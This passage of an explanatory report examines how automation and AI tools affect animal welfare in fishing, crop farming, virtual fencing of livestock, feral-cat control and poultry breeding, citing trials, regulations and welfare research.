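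If Parliament approves the levy, farms will have a reason to reduce recorded deaths as well as actual ones. They could classify more fish as lost for "other" reasons, or send weakened fish to slaughter boats beside the cages during delousing. Moldal and colleagues already want farms to report how many fish they kill this way. This slaughter may spare dying fish some suffering, but if the levy doesn't count them as deaths, a farm could continue with harsh treatments and pay little. The state would need a common definition of mortality and a way to check the records. Even then, a farm would pay no levy on a salmon that reached slaughter weight with damaged eyes and open wounds.

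## Automation on fishing boats

Automation on fishing boats can change how wild fish die and how many die, but it has little effect on how they live. Unlike farmed salmon, which spend their whole lives in conditions that people choose, wild fish usually meet people only when a crew catches them.

### How fish die at sea

Capture can take from seconds to days. Fish swim ahead of a trawl net until they tire and fall back into its closed end, where the growing catch crushes them. As the crew hauls the net up, the water pressure drops and gas in the fish's swim bladders expands, sometimes pushing their stomachs out through their mouths. *Wild Fish Welfare in UK Commercial Sea Fisheries* cites a review of 85 articles on 150 species that found higher death rates in trawls and seines (nets that surround a school) than in gillnets, on hooks or in traps.

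Crews rarely stun the fish that survive this. Most of them suffocate in air or ice, or die while workers bleed or gut them. To find out how long fish stay conscious, scientists record brain activity, usually checking whether the brain still responds to light. The times below come from *Humane slaughter of wild-caught fish* (James, Amarasinghe and colleagues, 2025) and *Methods used to kill fish* (Robb and Kestin, 2002).

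| Treatment | Species | Time to loss of consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Left in air at 14 °C | Rainbow trout | 3.0 minutes |
| Left in air at 2 °C | Rainbow trout | 9.6 minutes |
| Put in ice slurry | Rainbow trout | 9.6 minutes |
| Left in air at 22 °C | Gilthead sea bream | 5.5 minutes |
| Gills cut without stunning | Atlantic salmon | 4.5 minutes |
| Stored in dry bins on a boat | Cod and haddock | Still conscious after 2 hours |

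Ice keeps trout flesh fresh but can prolong the fish's suffocation, because cold roughly triples the time it takes. In Dutch research cited by Fishcount, fish took 25 to 65 minutes to lose consciousness after gutting. How much these times matter depends on whether fish can suffer. James and colleagues say scientific research supports a consensus that they can, although *Fish welfare in a changing world* notes the question remains controversial.

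Many fish die before they reach the deck. In *Investigating the effects of pelagic trawling on the welfare of Atlantic herring*, Tomás, Behrens and colleagues (2024) sampled 495 herring from five hauls by a commercial trawler in the North Sea. After the crew pumped the catch aboard, the researchers judged 96% of the herring they tested to be dead because the fish didn't right themselves, move their gill covers or react to a pinch. On average the fish had lost 95% of their scales.

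Some of those herring may still have been conscious, because reflexes can disappear before brain activity does. The share that die varies between hauls, and the crew said fish are sometimes still alive when they reach the factory many hours later. But on these trips, killing the fish by machine on deck would have been too late for nearly all of the herring.

### Shinkei's robot

Shinkei Systems, a Californian company founded in 2021, has automated ike jime, a Japanese method of killing fish by driving a spike into the brain and then bleeding them. Fast Company Middle East's *These ingenious new robots are helping fishing crews catch salmon more humanely* describes how the company's robot, Poseidon, works. A crew member puts the fish into a metal box on the deck. Cameras film it, and software identifies the species and locates the brain and gills. The robot pushes a spike through a half-inch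 spot on the skull, cuts the gills and drops the fish into ice. The cycle takes about six seconds.

To train the software, the company asked fishers to bring in about 50 species, dissected fish in its laboratory, and photographed the fish from every angle so that the robot could recognize one that went in crooked or upside down. Flounder and swordfish are still too awkwardly shaped for the robot. According to heise online's *Ikejime*, the robot doesn't destroy the spinal cord, a further step that some people add by hand. That step mainly stops the body from twitching, and a fish whose brain has been destroyed is unconscious without it.

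Shinkei had robots on three boats in July 2025 (Jones, 2025, *AI helps traditional Japanese fish-killing method get a robotic upgrade*) and on ten by September (FoodNavigator-USA, 2025, *AI-powered humane fishing startup expands with $22M in venture capital*). By then it had raised $30 million. In July 2026 it introduced a robot nearly 60% smaller for the salmon boats of Cook Inlet, Alaska (Ohlemeier, 2026, *Seafood Robotics Company Shinkei Systems Introduces Seremoni Grade Salmon*).

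The robots process a tiny share of the world's catch. Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shinkei Sticks It To Fish* (2025) reported a few thousand pounds a week. At 5,000 pounds a week, they would process about 118 tonnes a year, or one tonne in every 780,000 of the world's wild catch. The salmon boats have probably raised the amount since then.

### When better flesh means a quicker death

Shinkei lends crews the robot for free, pays them more than the market price for their fish and sells the fish under its own brand. In 2025, 12 ounces cost about $28. Customers pay for the quality of the flesh. A fish that struggles as it suffocates builds up lactic acid, which softens the flesh and makes it spoil sooner. Shinkei says its fish keep for two to three weeks, compared with five to seven days for most other fish.

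Shinkei's founder, Saif Khawaja, first tried to build a sensor that would make a louder noise as a fish became more stressed. He found that nobody wanted to listen to it, and focused on taste and price instead. The company now treats a quick death as a way to make a better product. This gives it a stronger reason to kill fish quickly than most of the industry has, as long as killing them quickly does improve the product.

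Fish welfare and the industry's interests don't always go together. *Humane stunning or stun/killing in the slaughter of wild-caught finfish* (James, Prats Aparicio and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a commercial boat in which Chilean jack mackerel kept better after suffocating in ice water than after a blow to the head. In another study, electrical stunning would have spared herring suffering but damaged the fillets too much for the industry to accept. Some boats also use electric currents that hold fish still without making them unconscious, which makes bleeding safer for the crew, but the fish still feel the cut.

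Nobody is paying for texture at all in the more than half of wild-caught fish that become fishmeal and oil.

### Does the spike work, and how long do fish wait for it?

Good evidence supports spiking when the spike hits the brain. Robb and Kestin report that salmon and eels then lose consciousness at once. If the spike misses, the fish is injured and disabled but still conscious, and Poseidon would then cut its gills. An unstunned salmon takes about four and a half minutes to lose consciousness after its gills are cut.

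The robot's miss rate is therefore the most important thing to know about it, and no independent test appears to have measured it. The second review by James and colleagues found 223 studies of humane killing methods for species that people catch in the wild. Only 12 used fish taken directly from the wild, and seven of those took place on boats. Only one article recorded brain activity at sea, in a test of electrical stunning on a research vessel. The Humane Slaughter Association, which published the other report by James and colleagues, said in May 2025 that scientists had yet to verify any stunning method on commercial boats.

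Watching the fish is an unreliable way to tell whether the spike worked. Fast Company Middle East reports that the robot puts the fish in ice before it can thrash, but cold paralyses a fish's muscles before it loses consciousness, so a fish that the spike missed could lie just as still. Researchers could instead record brain activity in a sample of fish as they leave the machine, or dissect the heads to see where the spike went. At 600 fish an hour, even a 2% miss rate would leave 12 fish an hour conscious while they bled.

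The other unknown is how long the fish would wait for the robot. Suppose a crew lands 100 live fish at once and feeds them to the robot at six seconds each, so that the last one waits ten minutes. If the fish lose consciousness after three minutes in air, as trout do at 14 °C, about 70 of them will pass out before the robot reaches them. The robot would spare each of the other 30 at most three minutes of conscious suffocation. If the fish are cod, which can stay conscious for two hours, it would spare each of them more than an hour and a half.

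Crews can shorten the wait by landing fish more slowly or keeping them in water. Some high-end boats let fish recover in a tank before killing them, according to Recall's *90% of "American" Fish Gets Processed in China* (2026), an automated summary of a talk by Khawaja. Shinkei has a commercial reason to encourage this, because stress before the spike harms the flesh too. But the robot doesn't shorten the time before landing, when a fish may spend hours on a hook or in a gillnet, which can hold it by the gill covers.

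### How much of the catch it could reach

The smallest haul that Tomás and colleagues sampled weighed 200 tonnes, which is about a million fish if a herring weighs 200 grams. The crew pumped each haul aboard in roughly half an hour. One Poseidon would need 69 days to kill a million fish.

The robot is much better suited to salmon. Fishers in Alaska caught about 200 million salmon in 2025. In principle, 463 robots could kill that many by working 12 hours a day for 60 days, but the fleet would need far more because the catch comes in peaks and is spread across many small boats. Even if robots killed all of these salmon, that would be less than 0.02% of the wild fish that people catch each year.

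Price is another limit. Retailers and other industry members told James and colleagues that the first sellers of humanely killed fish may be able to charge more, but that this premium would probably disappear once humane killing became standard. Shinkei's business depends on a premium, so it may work best while most other fish are still left to suffocate.

For fisheries that pump their catch, electrical stunning inside the pipe looks more promising. Fish farms already use it, and it can stun large numbers of fish of different sizes without anyone handling them. No fishing fleet had adopted it by the time of the 2025 report. The fish would also have to be alive when they reached the stunner, and few of those on the herring trawler were.

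### Does better fish-finding kill more fish?

Other software helps crews find fish. Sonar shows schools near the boat. Some prediction services combine satellite measurements of temperature and plankton with past catches to estimate where fish will gather. Tuna fleets use drifting buoys whose echo sounders report how much fish is underneath. Machines can also speed up the catching. China is testing a robot at sea that fishes for squid by imitating human movements, with the aim of improving efficiency (Bela, 2026, *China puts world’s first smart squid fishing robot to the test*).

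Whether such tools kill more animals depends largely on what the law limits. For example, a hypothetical boat catches 10 tonnes a day for 100 days a year until better predictions raise its daily catch to 12.5 tonnes.

| What the law limits | Days at sea | Catch |
|---|---|---|
| Catch, at 1,000 tonnes | 80 | 1,000 tonnes |
| Time, at 100 days | 100 | 1,250 tonnes |
| Nothing | 100 or more | 1,250 tonnes or more |

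Under a catch limit, the boat saves a fifth of its days at sea, and the fuel for them, without killing more fish, but under a limit on days it kills a quarter more. In Alaska's Bristol Bay, managers instead make sure that enough salmon escape to spawn. Contrary's *Commercial Fishermen* notes that sonar and GPS have made schools easier to find, but in a fishery like this the number of salmon left for the boats stays much the same.

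Catch limits don't fully determine how many fish are killed. The boat could spend its 20 spare days catching a species without a limit. Limits are also usually set by weight, and 1,000 tonnes is 2 million fish of 500 grams but 4 million of 250 grams, so sonar that helps crews find bigger fish could reduce the number killed. Where there is no limit, better fish-finding may also deplete the stock, and catches would then fall. The world's wild catch has stayed within a narrow range since the late 1980s even though equipment has improved, which suggests that the supply of fish and the rules now limit the catch more than the difficulty of finding fish does.

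The same reasoning applies to Khawaja's claim that earning more from each fish prevents overfishing. Crews could earn more from the same number of fish if a catch limit is enforced, but otherwise a higher price gives them a reason to catch more.

### Sorting, releasing and filming

AI can also help crews deal with bycatch, the animals they catch unintentionally. One system, AquaSort, uses underwater cameras to sort invasive pink salmon. Its developers completed field tests in northern Norway, according to ECO Magazine's *AI powered salmon sorting system proves successful in Norway* (2026). A successful sorting test doesn't show how many released fish survive, which can matter more than sorting accuracy.

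In a hypothetical example, a net catches 1,000 unwanted fish. Software recognizes 900 of them and the crew releases those, but 40% die afterwards. The 100 fish the software misses also die, bringing the total to 460. Raising the software's accuracy from 90% to 99% would cut the deaths to 406, while halving the death rate after release instead would cut them to 280.

The herring study suggests that release has to come early. If 96% of the fish are dead by the time the pump has brought them aboard, even perfect sorting on deck could save no more than 4%, and scale loss makes those fish less likely to survive. Crews do better to identify the school by sonar before they set the net, or to let unwanted fish out while the net is still in the water. For fish that come aboard alive, *Fish welfare in a changing world* recommends simple reflex checks, which help predict survival, cost nothing and show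 crews when their handling is too rough.

Regulators in some fisheries require cameras that film the deck, and software can search the footage for the moments when fish come aboard or go over the side. This monitoring can make catch limits harder to evade, because a crew that throws back small or unwanted fish can no longer leave them out of its records. If those fish count towards the limit, the crew also has a reason to avoid catching them. The monitoring doesn't make death quicker for the fish that are caught.

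The same footage could record how long fish lie on deck before someone kills them. Industry members told James and colleagues that welfare schemes are hard to audit on boats, and cameras would make this easier.

### Which stage each tool changes

| Tool | Stage it changes |
|---|---|
| Satellite prediction, buoys and sonar | The search, and so how many fish die if nothing limits the catch |
| Sonar that identifies species and estimates quantity | Which fish enter the net, and how many at once |
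| Sorting and release | What happens to unwanted fish that are still alive |
| Poseidon | The final minutes or hours of fish that reach the deck alive |
| Deck cameras | None directly, but they help to enforce rules on all of them |

These tools do the least to address pursuit and crushing in the net, which kill most of the fish in some hauls. Tomás and colleagues found more stress hormone and lactate in the blood of herring from larger catches, and signs that longer tows upset the fish's balance of salt and water. Sonar that estimates the size of a school could help a skipper catch less at a time and stop towing sooner. But the skipper would then need more hauls to catch the same tonnage, and would earn nothing extra for smaller hauls if the herring is sold for fishmeal.

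## Crop fields, grazing land and wild animals

Crop farmers, unlike fishing crews, kill wild animals mostly unintentionally, by removing the plants the animals live on or by driving machines over them. Graziers affect wild animals through fences and the land their herds use. Automation can change these effects, and it also gives people more selective ways to kill species they regard as pests.

### Spraying only the weeds

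Farmers usually spray herbicide over a whole field. See & Spray, made by the US machinery company John Deere, uses cameras along the spray boom to recognize weeds and opens only the nozzles above them. John Deere (2025) reports that farmers used it on more than five million acres in 2025 and cut their use of non-residual herbicides, which kill weeds that are already growing, by nearly half. *See & Spray™ Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024* (2024) reports an average saving of 59% the year before, on about a fifth of that area. The smaller saving in 2025 is probably due in part to unusually abundant weeds, since the machine saves little in a field full of them.

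These are John Deere's own figures, but its income depends partly on them. The company charges $5 for each acre of growing crop the machine leaves unsprayed, so the company and the farmer both gain from spraying less.

Laser weeders, such as the one sold by the US company Carbon Robotics, use no herbicide. Cameras locate each weed seedling and a laser burns it. The laser heats very little of the ground. A beam 2 millimetres wide that hits 100 weeds in a square metre heats about 0.03% of the surface. However, it may also burn insects sitting on the weeds.

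Using less herbicide doesn't necessarily leave more food for animals. Herbicides harm birds largely by killing the plants that their insect prey live on. In *Pesticide Use on Cereals and the Survival of Grey Partridge Chicks*, a field experiment, Rands (1985) found larger broods where farmers had left the edges of cereal fields unsprayed, because the chicks had more insects to eat. A camera sprayer that kills every weed with half the herbicide would leave the chicks with no more insects than before. The farmer could help them by setting the camera to spare weeds that hardly affect the crop, but under per-acre pricing the only financial reward would be the herbicide saved.

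The case is stronger for insecticides, because fewer insects die if the sprayer treats only infested plants. Research on precision spraying has focused on chemicals, weeds and yields, so its effect on the numbers of insects, birds and small mammals is still largely inferred.

### Fawns in the grass, mice in the wheat

A young roe deer lies still to hide from danger, which protects it from foxes but not from mowers. According to *Automated Detection and Recognition of Wildlife Using Thermal Cameras*, wider and faster mowing machines injure or kill thousands of wild animals a year.

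Drones with thermal cameras can find fawns before the farmer starts mowing. *No Effect of a Commercially Used Odor Repellent* describes a typical search at a height of 40 metres. At that height, a fawn appears as a warm spot about 3.5 pixels across, just above the three-pixel minimum researchers recommend for reliable detection, and each image covers a strip 37 metres wide. At 5 metres per second, the drone could scan about 66 hectares an hour, before allowing for turns, battery changes and stops to move fawns. An earlier infrared system scanned 3 hectares an hour.

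Searching for fawns with a thermal camera works best early in the morning, before the sun warms the meadow and hides their heat. *Spatial scaling in bed‐site selection by roe deer fawns*, based on more than 600 places where fawns had lain, recommends starting with meadows near small woods, especially if farmers have already mown the surrounding fields. Fawns are likely to hide in dense vegetation, where a camera is most likely to miss them. *Automatic Detection of Animals in Mowing Operations Using Thermal Cameras* tested thermal imaging for use on the mower itself. The system detected nearly 100% of the test animals even at working speed, but did poorly with a chicken in the densest grass because the grass and the bird's feathers blocked its heat. All the recordings came from one day of stable weather, so the detection rate could be lower on a hot afternoon.

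A much cheaper method also works well. *Use of aerial thermography to reduce mortality of roe deer fawns* cites a study in which people put black plastic sacks on poles in the meadow to frighten the mothers. The mothers moved 18 of the 22 fawns lying near the sacks that same day and three more the next. This takes about one sack per hectare, which is a lot of work on a large farm. The scent repellent in the other study had no effect.

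Detecting animals is less useful for mice at harvest. Tew and Macdonald (1993), in *The Effects of Harvest on Arable Wood Mice*, tracked 33 mice by radio. The combine harvester killed one, and predators then took 17, mostly because the mice had lost their cover. A camera on the combine could have saved at most the mouse that the harvester killed, while strips of standing crop might have protected some of the others. Whether to count the mice that predators took as deaths from farming is partly a philosophical question. Fischer and Lamey (2018) argue in *Field Deaths in Plant Agriculture* that the answer greatly changes any estimate of how many animals crop farming kills.

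### How a virtual fence teaches cattle to turn back

A virtual fence keeps animals inside a boundary that the farmer draws on a phone. Each animal wears a collar that tracks its position by satellite. Nofence, a Norwegian company, has sold more than 200,000 of these collars. Its collar plays a rising series of tones as a cow nears the boundary. The sound stops if she turns round, but if she keeps going, she gets an electric pulse of 0.2 joules after the fifteenth tone. After three pulses, the system classes her as escaped and stops the pulses, so she can walk back in without a shock.

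With virtual fencing, a cow has to learn that a sound predicts a shock and that turning round prevents the shock. De Bruijn, Burgers and colleagues (2025) taught cows this over four days in a Dutch trial, reported in *Effects of virtual fencing on behavior, cortisol concentrations, feed intake*. They began with one virtual boundary five metres inside an ordinary electric fence and added another side each day until the cows were fully enclosed.

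Sheep learn about as quickly. Brodin's *What Is It Like to Be a Sheep Behind a Virtual Fence?* describes a study by Silje Eftang at the Norwegian University of Life Sciences, which found that sheep new to virtual fences avoided shocks as well as experienced ones by the fourth or fifth day. Some sheep turned at the first tone, while others grazed inside the warning zone and seemed to know exactly which tone came before the shock.

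Pinto, Bodt and colleagues (2026), in *Animal Individual Factors Dictate Learning Strategy*, followed 171 beef cattle in Germany through 12 days of training with collars that give a warning before a shock. The collars gave 3,817 warnings and 1,544 shocks, or about nine shocks per animal. The share of warnings that ended without a shock rose from half on the first day to 83% on the twelfth. Learning was uneven, and differences between individual animals accounted for 39% of the variation in performance.

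### Shocks and stress

According to AgTechNavigator's *Nofence pushes back on welfare concerns as it tops 200,000 collars* (2026), Nofence says that when its customers' animals reach the boundary, a warning sound is enough to avoid a shock more than 96% of the time. UC ANR (2026), the University of California's agricultural advisory service, reports more than 90% from its own trials. Critics in *Stakeholder Challenges and Opportunities of GPS Shock Collars* cite two trials in which 28% and 40% of warnings ended in a shock.

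Much of the gap probably arises because researchers counted at different stages, and animals get most of their shocks while learning. The percentage alone also doesn't show how many shocks an animal gets. If 4% of warnings end in a shock, a cow that triggers five warnings a day gets one shock every five days, while a cow that triggers 100 gets four a day. The Animal Welfare Committee, which advises the UK government, reports in its *Opinion on the welfare implications of using virtual fencing systems* (2022) that two or three animals often receive 30 to 50% of a herd's warnings. These may be bold animals looking for fresh grass, slow learners, or low-ranking animals that others push towards the boundary.

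Most controlled studies find no more stress with virtual fences than with electric ones. Campbell, Lea and colleagues (2019), in *Virtual Fencing Is Comparable to Electric Tape Fencing*, kept 64 Australian steers behind virtual or electric fences for four weeks. Stress hormone levels in their dung didn't differ, but the steers with collars lay down for slightly less time, by under 20 minutes a day. They also gained less weight in one of the two batches. The Dutch trial kept half of its 64 dairy cows behind virtual fences and found no difference in behaviour, milk yield or stress hormone in milk and hair. By then the cows were getting about 0.2 shocks a day. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, cows learned better when the boundary moved daily than when it moved weekly.

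Liffen, Vaccargiu and colleagues (2026) reported more worrying results from a Swedish trial in *Welfare indicators for young dairy heifers managed with virtual fencing*. They kept 30 heifers on pasture for 110 days. The virtually fenced group had 60% more stress hormone in their hair than the group behind an electric fence, and gained 0.76 kilograms a day against 1.00. However, the electric fence lost power for part of the trial and the heifers walked through to fresh grass, which probably helped them grow. There was also only one group for each type of fence, so other differences between the paddocks could have affected the results. Observers saw no difference in how the two groups behaved. The researchers had to remove two heifers that kept testing the boundary and received five or more shocks in a day. One of them triggered as many as 619 warnings in a single day.

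Virtual fences may be harder on cattle when they are moved often. The Animal Welfare Committee cites a Tasmanian study in which dairy cows with a frequently moved virtual fence grazed less and had more stress hormone in their milk than cows behind electric fences. However, the researchers measured this while the cows were still learning how the virtual fence worked. Megan Verdon, who led the study, has since said in Dairy News Australia's *Virtual fencing legalised in NSW* that 2,500 milk samples showed no evidence of more stress.

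All of these trials compare the collar with an electric fence, so they show only that the collar is probably not much worse than another device that gives shocks, not that cattle don't mind it. One advantage of a wire is that cattle can see it and learn to avoid it by watching others, sometimes without touching it.

### More pasture, less wire

The argument for virtual fences is therefore strongest where farmers wouldn't otherwise use an electric fence on the same field. Lotten Valund, who studies the technology at the research institute RISE, told Min (2025), in *Sweden and Denmark will soon legalise virtual fencing*, that it lets farmers graze animals on wetlands, rocky ground and thick vegetation where they couldn't put up a fence. A cow that would otherwise stay in a barn might gain a summer outdoors in exchange for a few shocks, while one that already grazes behind wire gains much less.

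Less wire fencing benefits wild animals because wire can block their routes and trap or injure those that try to cross. Farmers can also move a boundary remotely when a field floods, keep cattle away from ground-nesting birds, and see on a map when an animal has stopped moving.

Some objections concern faults that engineers can reduce. Satellite positions can drift by a couple of metres, so a resting animal may get a warning or even a shock without moving. A farmer drawing a boundary from an office may leave the water trough outside it. A boundary that moves up behind a herd is more troubling, because a cow that has learned to turn round at a warning will turn towards the shock. The Animal Welfare Committee says a moving rear boundary should follow animals and never drive them. Gippsland Monitor reports that collars made by the New Zealand company Halter vibrate to encourage cows to walk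 in the right direction.

Others object to the shock itself. The committee's test is that a painful stimulus must bring a clear welfare benefit that no painless method could realistically deliver. *Some attributes of pasture-based systems as they relate to dairy cow welfare* says that collars using only sounds or rewards appear ineffective, which helps shock collars meet the requirement that no painless method would work. Whether they bring a clear welfare benefit depends on how the farmer uses them. Cows benefit if the software moves them to better grass each day, but a farmer who buys collars to save labour may also visit the herd less.

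A year-long US trial of virtual fencing reported 99% compliance for sheep and 96% for cattle, according to Nason (2026), in *Virtual fencing delivers 99pc sheep, 96pc cattle compliance in US grazing trial*. High compliance helps protect animals near a busy road, but it could reflect either clear signals or strong fear.

### Where virtual fencing is legal

European countries disagree about whether the shocks are acceptable. Norway allows the collars for sheep, goats and cattle, and the UK, Ireland, Spain and the Netherlands also permit them. Sweden banned them in 2018 over concerns about long-term welfare, but Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i djurskyddsförordning* (2025), an amendment in the Swedish statute book, has allowed them outdoors for cattle and sheep since 1 January 2026.

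In February 2026, Denmark notified the EU of a draft order that would permit virtual fences for cattle. The *Draft Order on minimum animal welfare requirements for the keeping of cattle* (Styrelsen for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri, 2026) limits each electric pulse from a collar to 0.2 joules, the strength that Nofence uses. Germany and Switzerland had not approved the collars when the German agricultural society DLG surveyed the market in *Virtual fences* (2025).

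RSPCA Assured, a private welfare certification scheme in Britain, is stricter than the law on shock-collar fencing. It bans the fencing on its dairy farms under standards that took effect on 20 April 2026, according to *Updated dairy cattle standards* (Taylor, 2026). The collar company Nofence objects that the same standards encourage farmers to plan how they rotate their pastures, which its collars make easier.

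Australian states decide whether to allow virtual fencing, and by January 2026 it was legal in all six states with dairy farming, according to Rural News Group (2026). The NSW Government allows it only for cattle and only inside a property's ordinary outer fence. Users need training and may not use devices that let a person shock an animal directly, and a review will follow after two years. South Australia must approve each system before farmers can buy it, according to PIRSA's *Virtual fencing becomes a reality in SA*. RSPCA Australia's *RSPCA Policy B7 Virtual fencing collars* (2026) supports painless methods instead, and accepts collars only where extensive research shows minimal harm.

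### Machines that kill cats

Feral cats kill many of Australia's small native mammals. Conservationists kill the cats with a device called the Felixer, which stands beside a track and scans whatever passes. Older units use laser rangefinders to recognize a cat by its shape and movement, and newer ones add a camera and AI. According to PestSmart, if the device identifies a cat, it sprays the animal's fur with a gel containing 8 milligrams of the poison 1080, which the cat swallows when it grooms itself.

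Felixer traps are meant to protect native species by reducing the number of cats, so their designers want above all to avoid poisoning anything else. In *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, 20 devices in South Australia fired at none of the 1,024 non-targets that passed them, including bilbies, bettongs, birds, people and vehicles. This caution also lets many cats get past. *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* reports that devices in the Strzelecki Desert fired at only 20 to 44% of the cats that walked in front of them.

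A device can miss most cats on a single pass and still spray most of them eventually if they keep coming back. If it fires at 30% of cats on each pass and the passes are independent, it will have sprayed 83% of cats after five passes. Mistaken sprayings of native animals also add up. Even if a device makes no errors in 1,024 passes, its true error rate could be as high as about 0.3%. If 1,000 native animals and ten cats pass the device, it would spray three cats and, at that upper limit, three native animals.

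Results from the desert may not apply elsewhere. *The bush turkey among the cats*, an essay published by 4S, a society for the social study of science, describes how the device misidentified a bush turkey and how its makers adapted a tool designed for dry country. The Australian Wildlife Conservancy, which helped develop the AI version, says the rate at which it mistakes other species for cats is "almost zero". Researchers in Tasmania still worry about young Tasmanian devils and want local species surveyed before anyone uses the devices there. An animal mistaken for a cat doesn't always die, because many native Australian animals tolerate 1080 well and some groom themselves less than cats do.

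A device that targets the right species can still kill it painfully. A cat that swallows 1080 may take hours to die and can have convulsions, although practitioners say they want to control cats as humanely as possible. The device does spare other animals the risk of eating poisoned bait. A recognition system could just as well trigger a quicker method, and developers in New Zealand have worked on AI cameras for traps that kill possums and rats but stay disarmed when a kea, a native parrot, comes near. At sea, engineers at Queensland University of Technology built a robot that recognizes crown-of-thorns starfish and injects them with a lethal substance to protect coral. In each case, the software's success is measured by which animals die, and people have to decide separately how much the animals' suffering counts.

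### Do higher yields leave more land for wildlife?

Farming's largest effect on wild animals comes from the land it occupies, which depends on yields:

*Land needed = production ÷ yield*

If precision farming raises yields by 25% and production stays the same, farmers need 20% less land. If they respond to higher profits by producing 25% more, they need the same amount of land as before, and if they produce 40% more, they need 12% more.

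Evidence is mixed on whether higher yields reduce the area of cropland. In *Green Revolution research saved an estimated 18 to 27 million hectares*, Stevenson, Villoria and colleagues (2013) used a model to estimate that, without the improved crop varieties that spread from the 1960s, the world would have had 18 to 27 million more hectares of cropland by 2004, or between 1 and 2% of the total. In *Agricultural intensification and changes in cultivated areas, 1970–2005*, Rudel, Schneider and colleagues (2009) examined actual changes across countries and found that yields and cropland most often grew together. Cropland shrank or stayed level mainly in countries that imported grain and paid farmers to set land aside.

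These findings are compatible, because cropland can grow and still be smaller than it would have been with lower yields. But even if higher yields spare land globally, they can still cause deforestation in some regions. Where they make a crop such as soybeans more profitable, they can encourage farmers to clear nearby forest, while lower prices lead farmers elsewhere to abandon cropland.

Many wild species benefit if governments protect the land that higher yields make unnecessary for farming. In *Reconciling Food Production and Biodiversity Conservation*, Phalan, Onial and colleagues (2011) counted birds and trees in Ghana and northern India. They found that, for the same amount of food, more species would have larger populations with high-yield farms and separate wild land than with wildlife-friendly farms spread over a larger area.

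Virtual fencing could instead extend livestock farming into wetlands and scrub. According to Valund, it lets farmers produce meat on land they couldn't fence before. This is good for cows that leave the barn, but its effects on wild species are mixed. Light grazing helps some plants and the insects that depend on them, while other species do better without cattle. How much land livestock need will also depend on whether cheaper production increases demand for animal products.

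### Would more habitat mean better lives?

Conservationists generally count a larger wild population as a success. People concerned with the welfare of individual animals disagree about whether it is one, because more habitat means more animals, many of which live very briefly.

In a stable population, an average of two offspring per pair of parents survive to breed. If a pair of frogs produces 2,000 eggs in a lifetime, 1,998 of them die before breeding. The philosopher Oscar Horta argues in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (2010) that most animals belong to species that reproduce like this, and that starvation, predation and disease therefore make suffering far more common than happiness in nature. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, applies this reasoning to land use in his essay *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*.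 On this view, returning a field to nature could be bad for animals overall.

An early death need not involve much suffering, however. Suppose the 1,998 young frogs live for three days each and the two survivors for five years each. The young then live 5,994 days in total and the survivors 3,650. If half of the young die before they can feel anything, the young experience only 2,997 days, and the two survivors experience more than all the others combined. Judging the frogs' welfare would still require knowing what those days are like.

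Heather Browning and Walter Veit argue in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023) that researchers have paid too little attention to good experiences such as play, exploration and eating, and shouldn't assume that wild lives are mostly bad. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng offered a mathematical argument in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995) that suffering predominates. He and Groff later found an error in the argument, and concluded in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019) that the corrected model doesn't show which of the two predominates.

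Some philosophers reject adding up good and bad experiences to decide whether animals should have somewhere to live. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka treat wild animals as sovereign communities with a right to their territory. By that standard, people wrong a herd of deer when they take its forest, however good or bad the average fawn's life is. This view is close to the account of welfare that values an animal living as its kind does, while Horta and Tomasik judge welfare by what animals feel.

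Even someone who cares only about what animals feel can't assume that farmland holds less suffering than the habitat it replaces. A wheat field has mice, worms and very large numbers of insects, and ploughing, spraying and harvesting kill many of them. Turning the field into woodland would change which species live there, how many young they have and how those young die, and ecologists have no measure of welfare that covers all those species.

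## Breeding, transport, slaughter and retail supply chains

A farmer can adjust a chicken's feed, air and light but can't change its genes. Breeding companies select those genes in small core flocks, and the changes take about four years to reach ordinary farms. AI now helps these companies choose which birds to breed. It also helps slaughterhouses monitor how workers handle animals and helps shops decide how much meat to order.

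### How breeders weigh growth against legs

A breeding company measures each candidate bird and its relatives, then estimates the bird's breeding value for each trait, meaning the genetic advantage or disadvantage it could pass on. A selection index combines these values into one score. With two traits, it could be:

*Index = (growth weight × breeding value for growth) − (leg weight × breeding value for leg defects)*

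Suppose Bird A has breeding values of +2 for growth and +1 for leg defects, while Bird B has +1.2 and −1. If the company weights growth at 0.8 and leg defects at −0.2, A scores 1.4 and B scores 1.16, so it breeds from A. If it weights them at 0.5 and −0.5, A scores 0.5 and B scores 1.1, so it breeds from B.

Some genes that speed growth also make leg defects more likely. *Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding* (2023), by Neeteson, Avendaño and colleagues, who work for Aviagen, reports a genetic correlation of 0.24 between body weight and leg defects in one group of the company's broilers. The table applies that figure to a simplified programme in which breeding values are known exactly and the top 38% of birds are used for breeding. It shows the changes over one generation in genetic standard deviations, which measure how much breeding values vary between birds.

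| Weight on growth | Weight on legs | Change in growth | Change in leg defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | +1.00 | +0.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.97 | −0.01 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | +0.88 | −0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.62 | −0.62 |

If the breeding company ignores leg health, the animals' legs get worse, although nobody intends this. Giving leg health a weight of 0.2 is enough to stop the decline and reduces progress in growth by only 3%. Improving leg health quickly reduces progress in growth much more.

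Real programmes cover 30 to 40 traits. A 2013 study that Neeteson and colleagues cite found that broiler breeders gave welfare traits 18 to 33% of the total selection weight. That share covers several traits, so it isn't directly comparable with the weights for leg traits in the table. Aviagen also refuses to breed from any bird with a visible leg defect, and uses X-rays to find bone problems that an examiner would miss.

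The company's records show growth and leg strength both improving between 2005 and 2022. Independent Canadian government data also show fewer leg problems in chickens since 1995. Leg health may still be poor despite these improvements. An older UK survey cited in *Automated pose estimation reveals walking characteristics associated with lameness in broilers* found that 27.6% of broilers walked badly and 3.3% could hardly walk. *Fast growth rate is associated with musculoskeletal biomechanical imbalance* reported that fast-growing broilers walked worse than two slower-growing strains at both 2 and 3 kilograms, so weight alone doesn't explain the difference. *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* cautions against blaming only selection for growth, because breeders have also given the birds larger breast muscles and different proportions.

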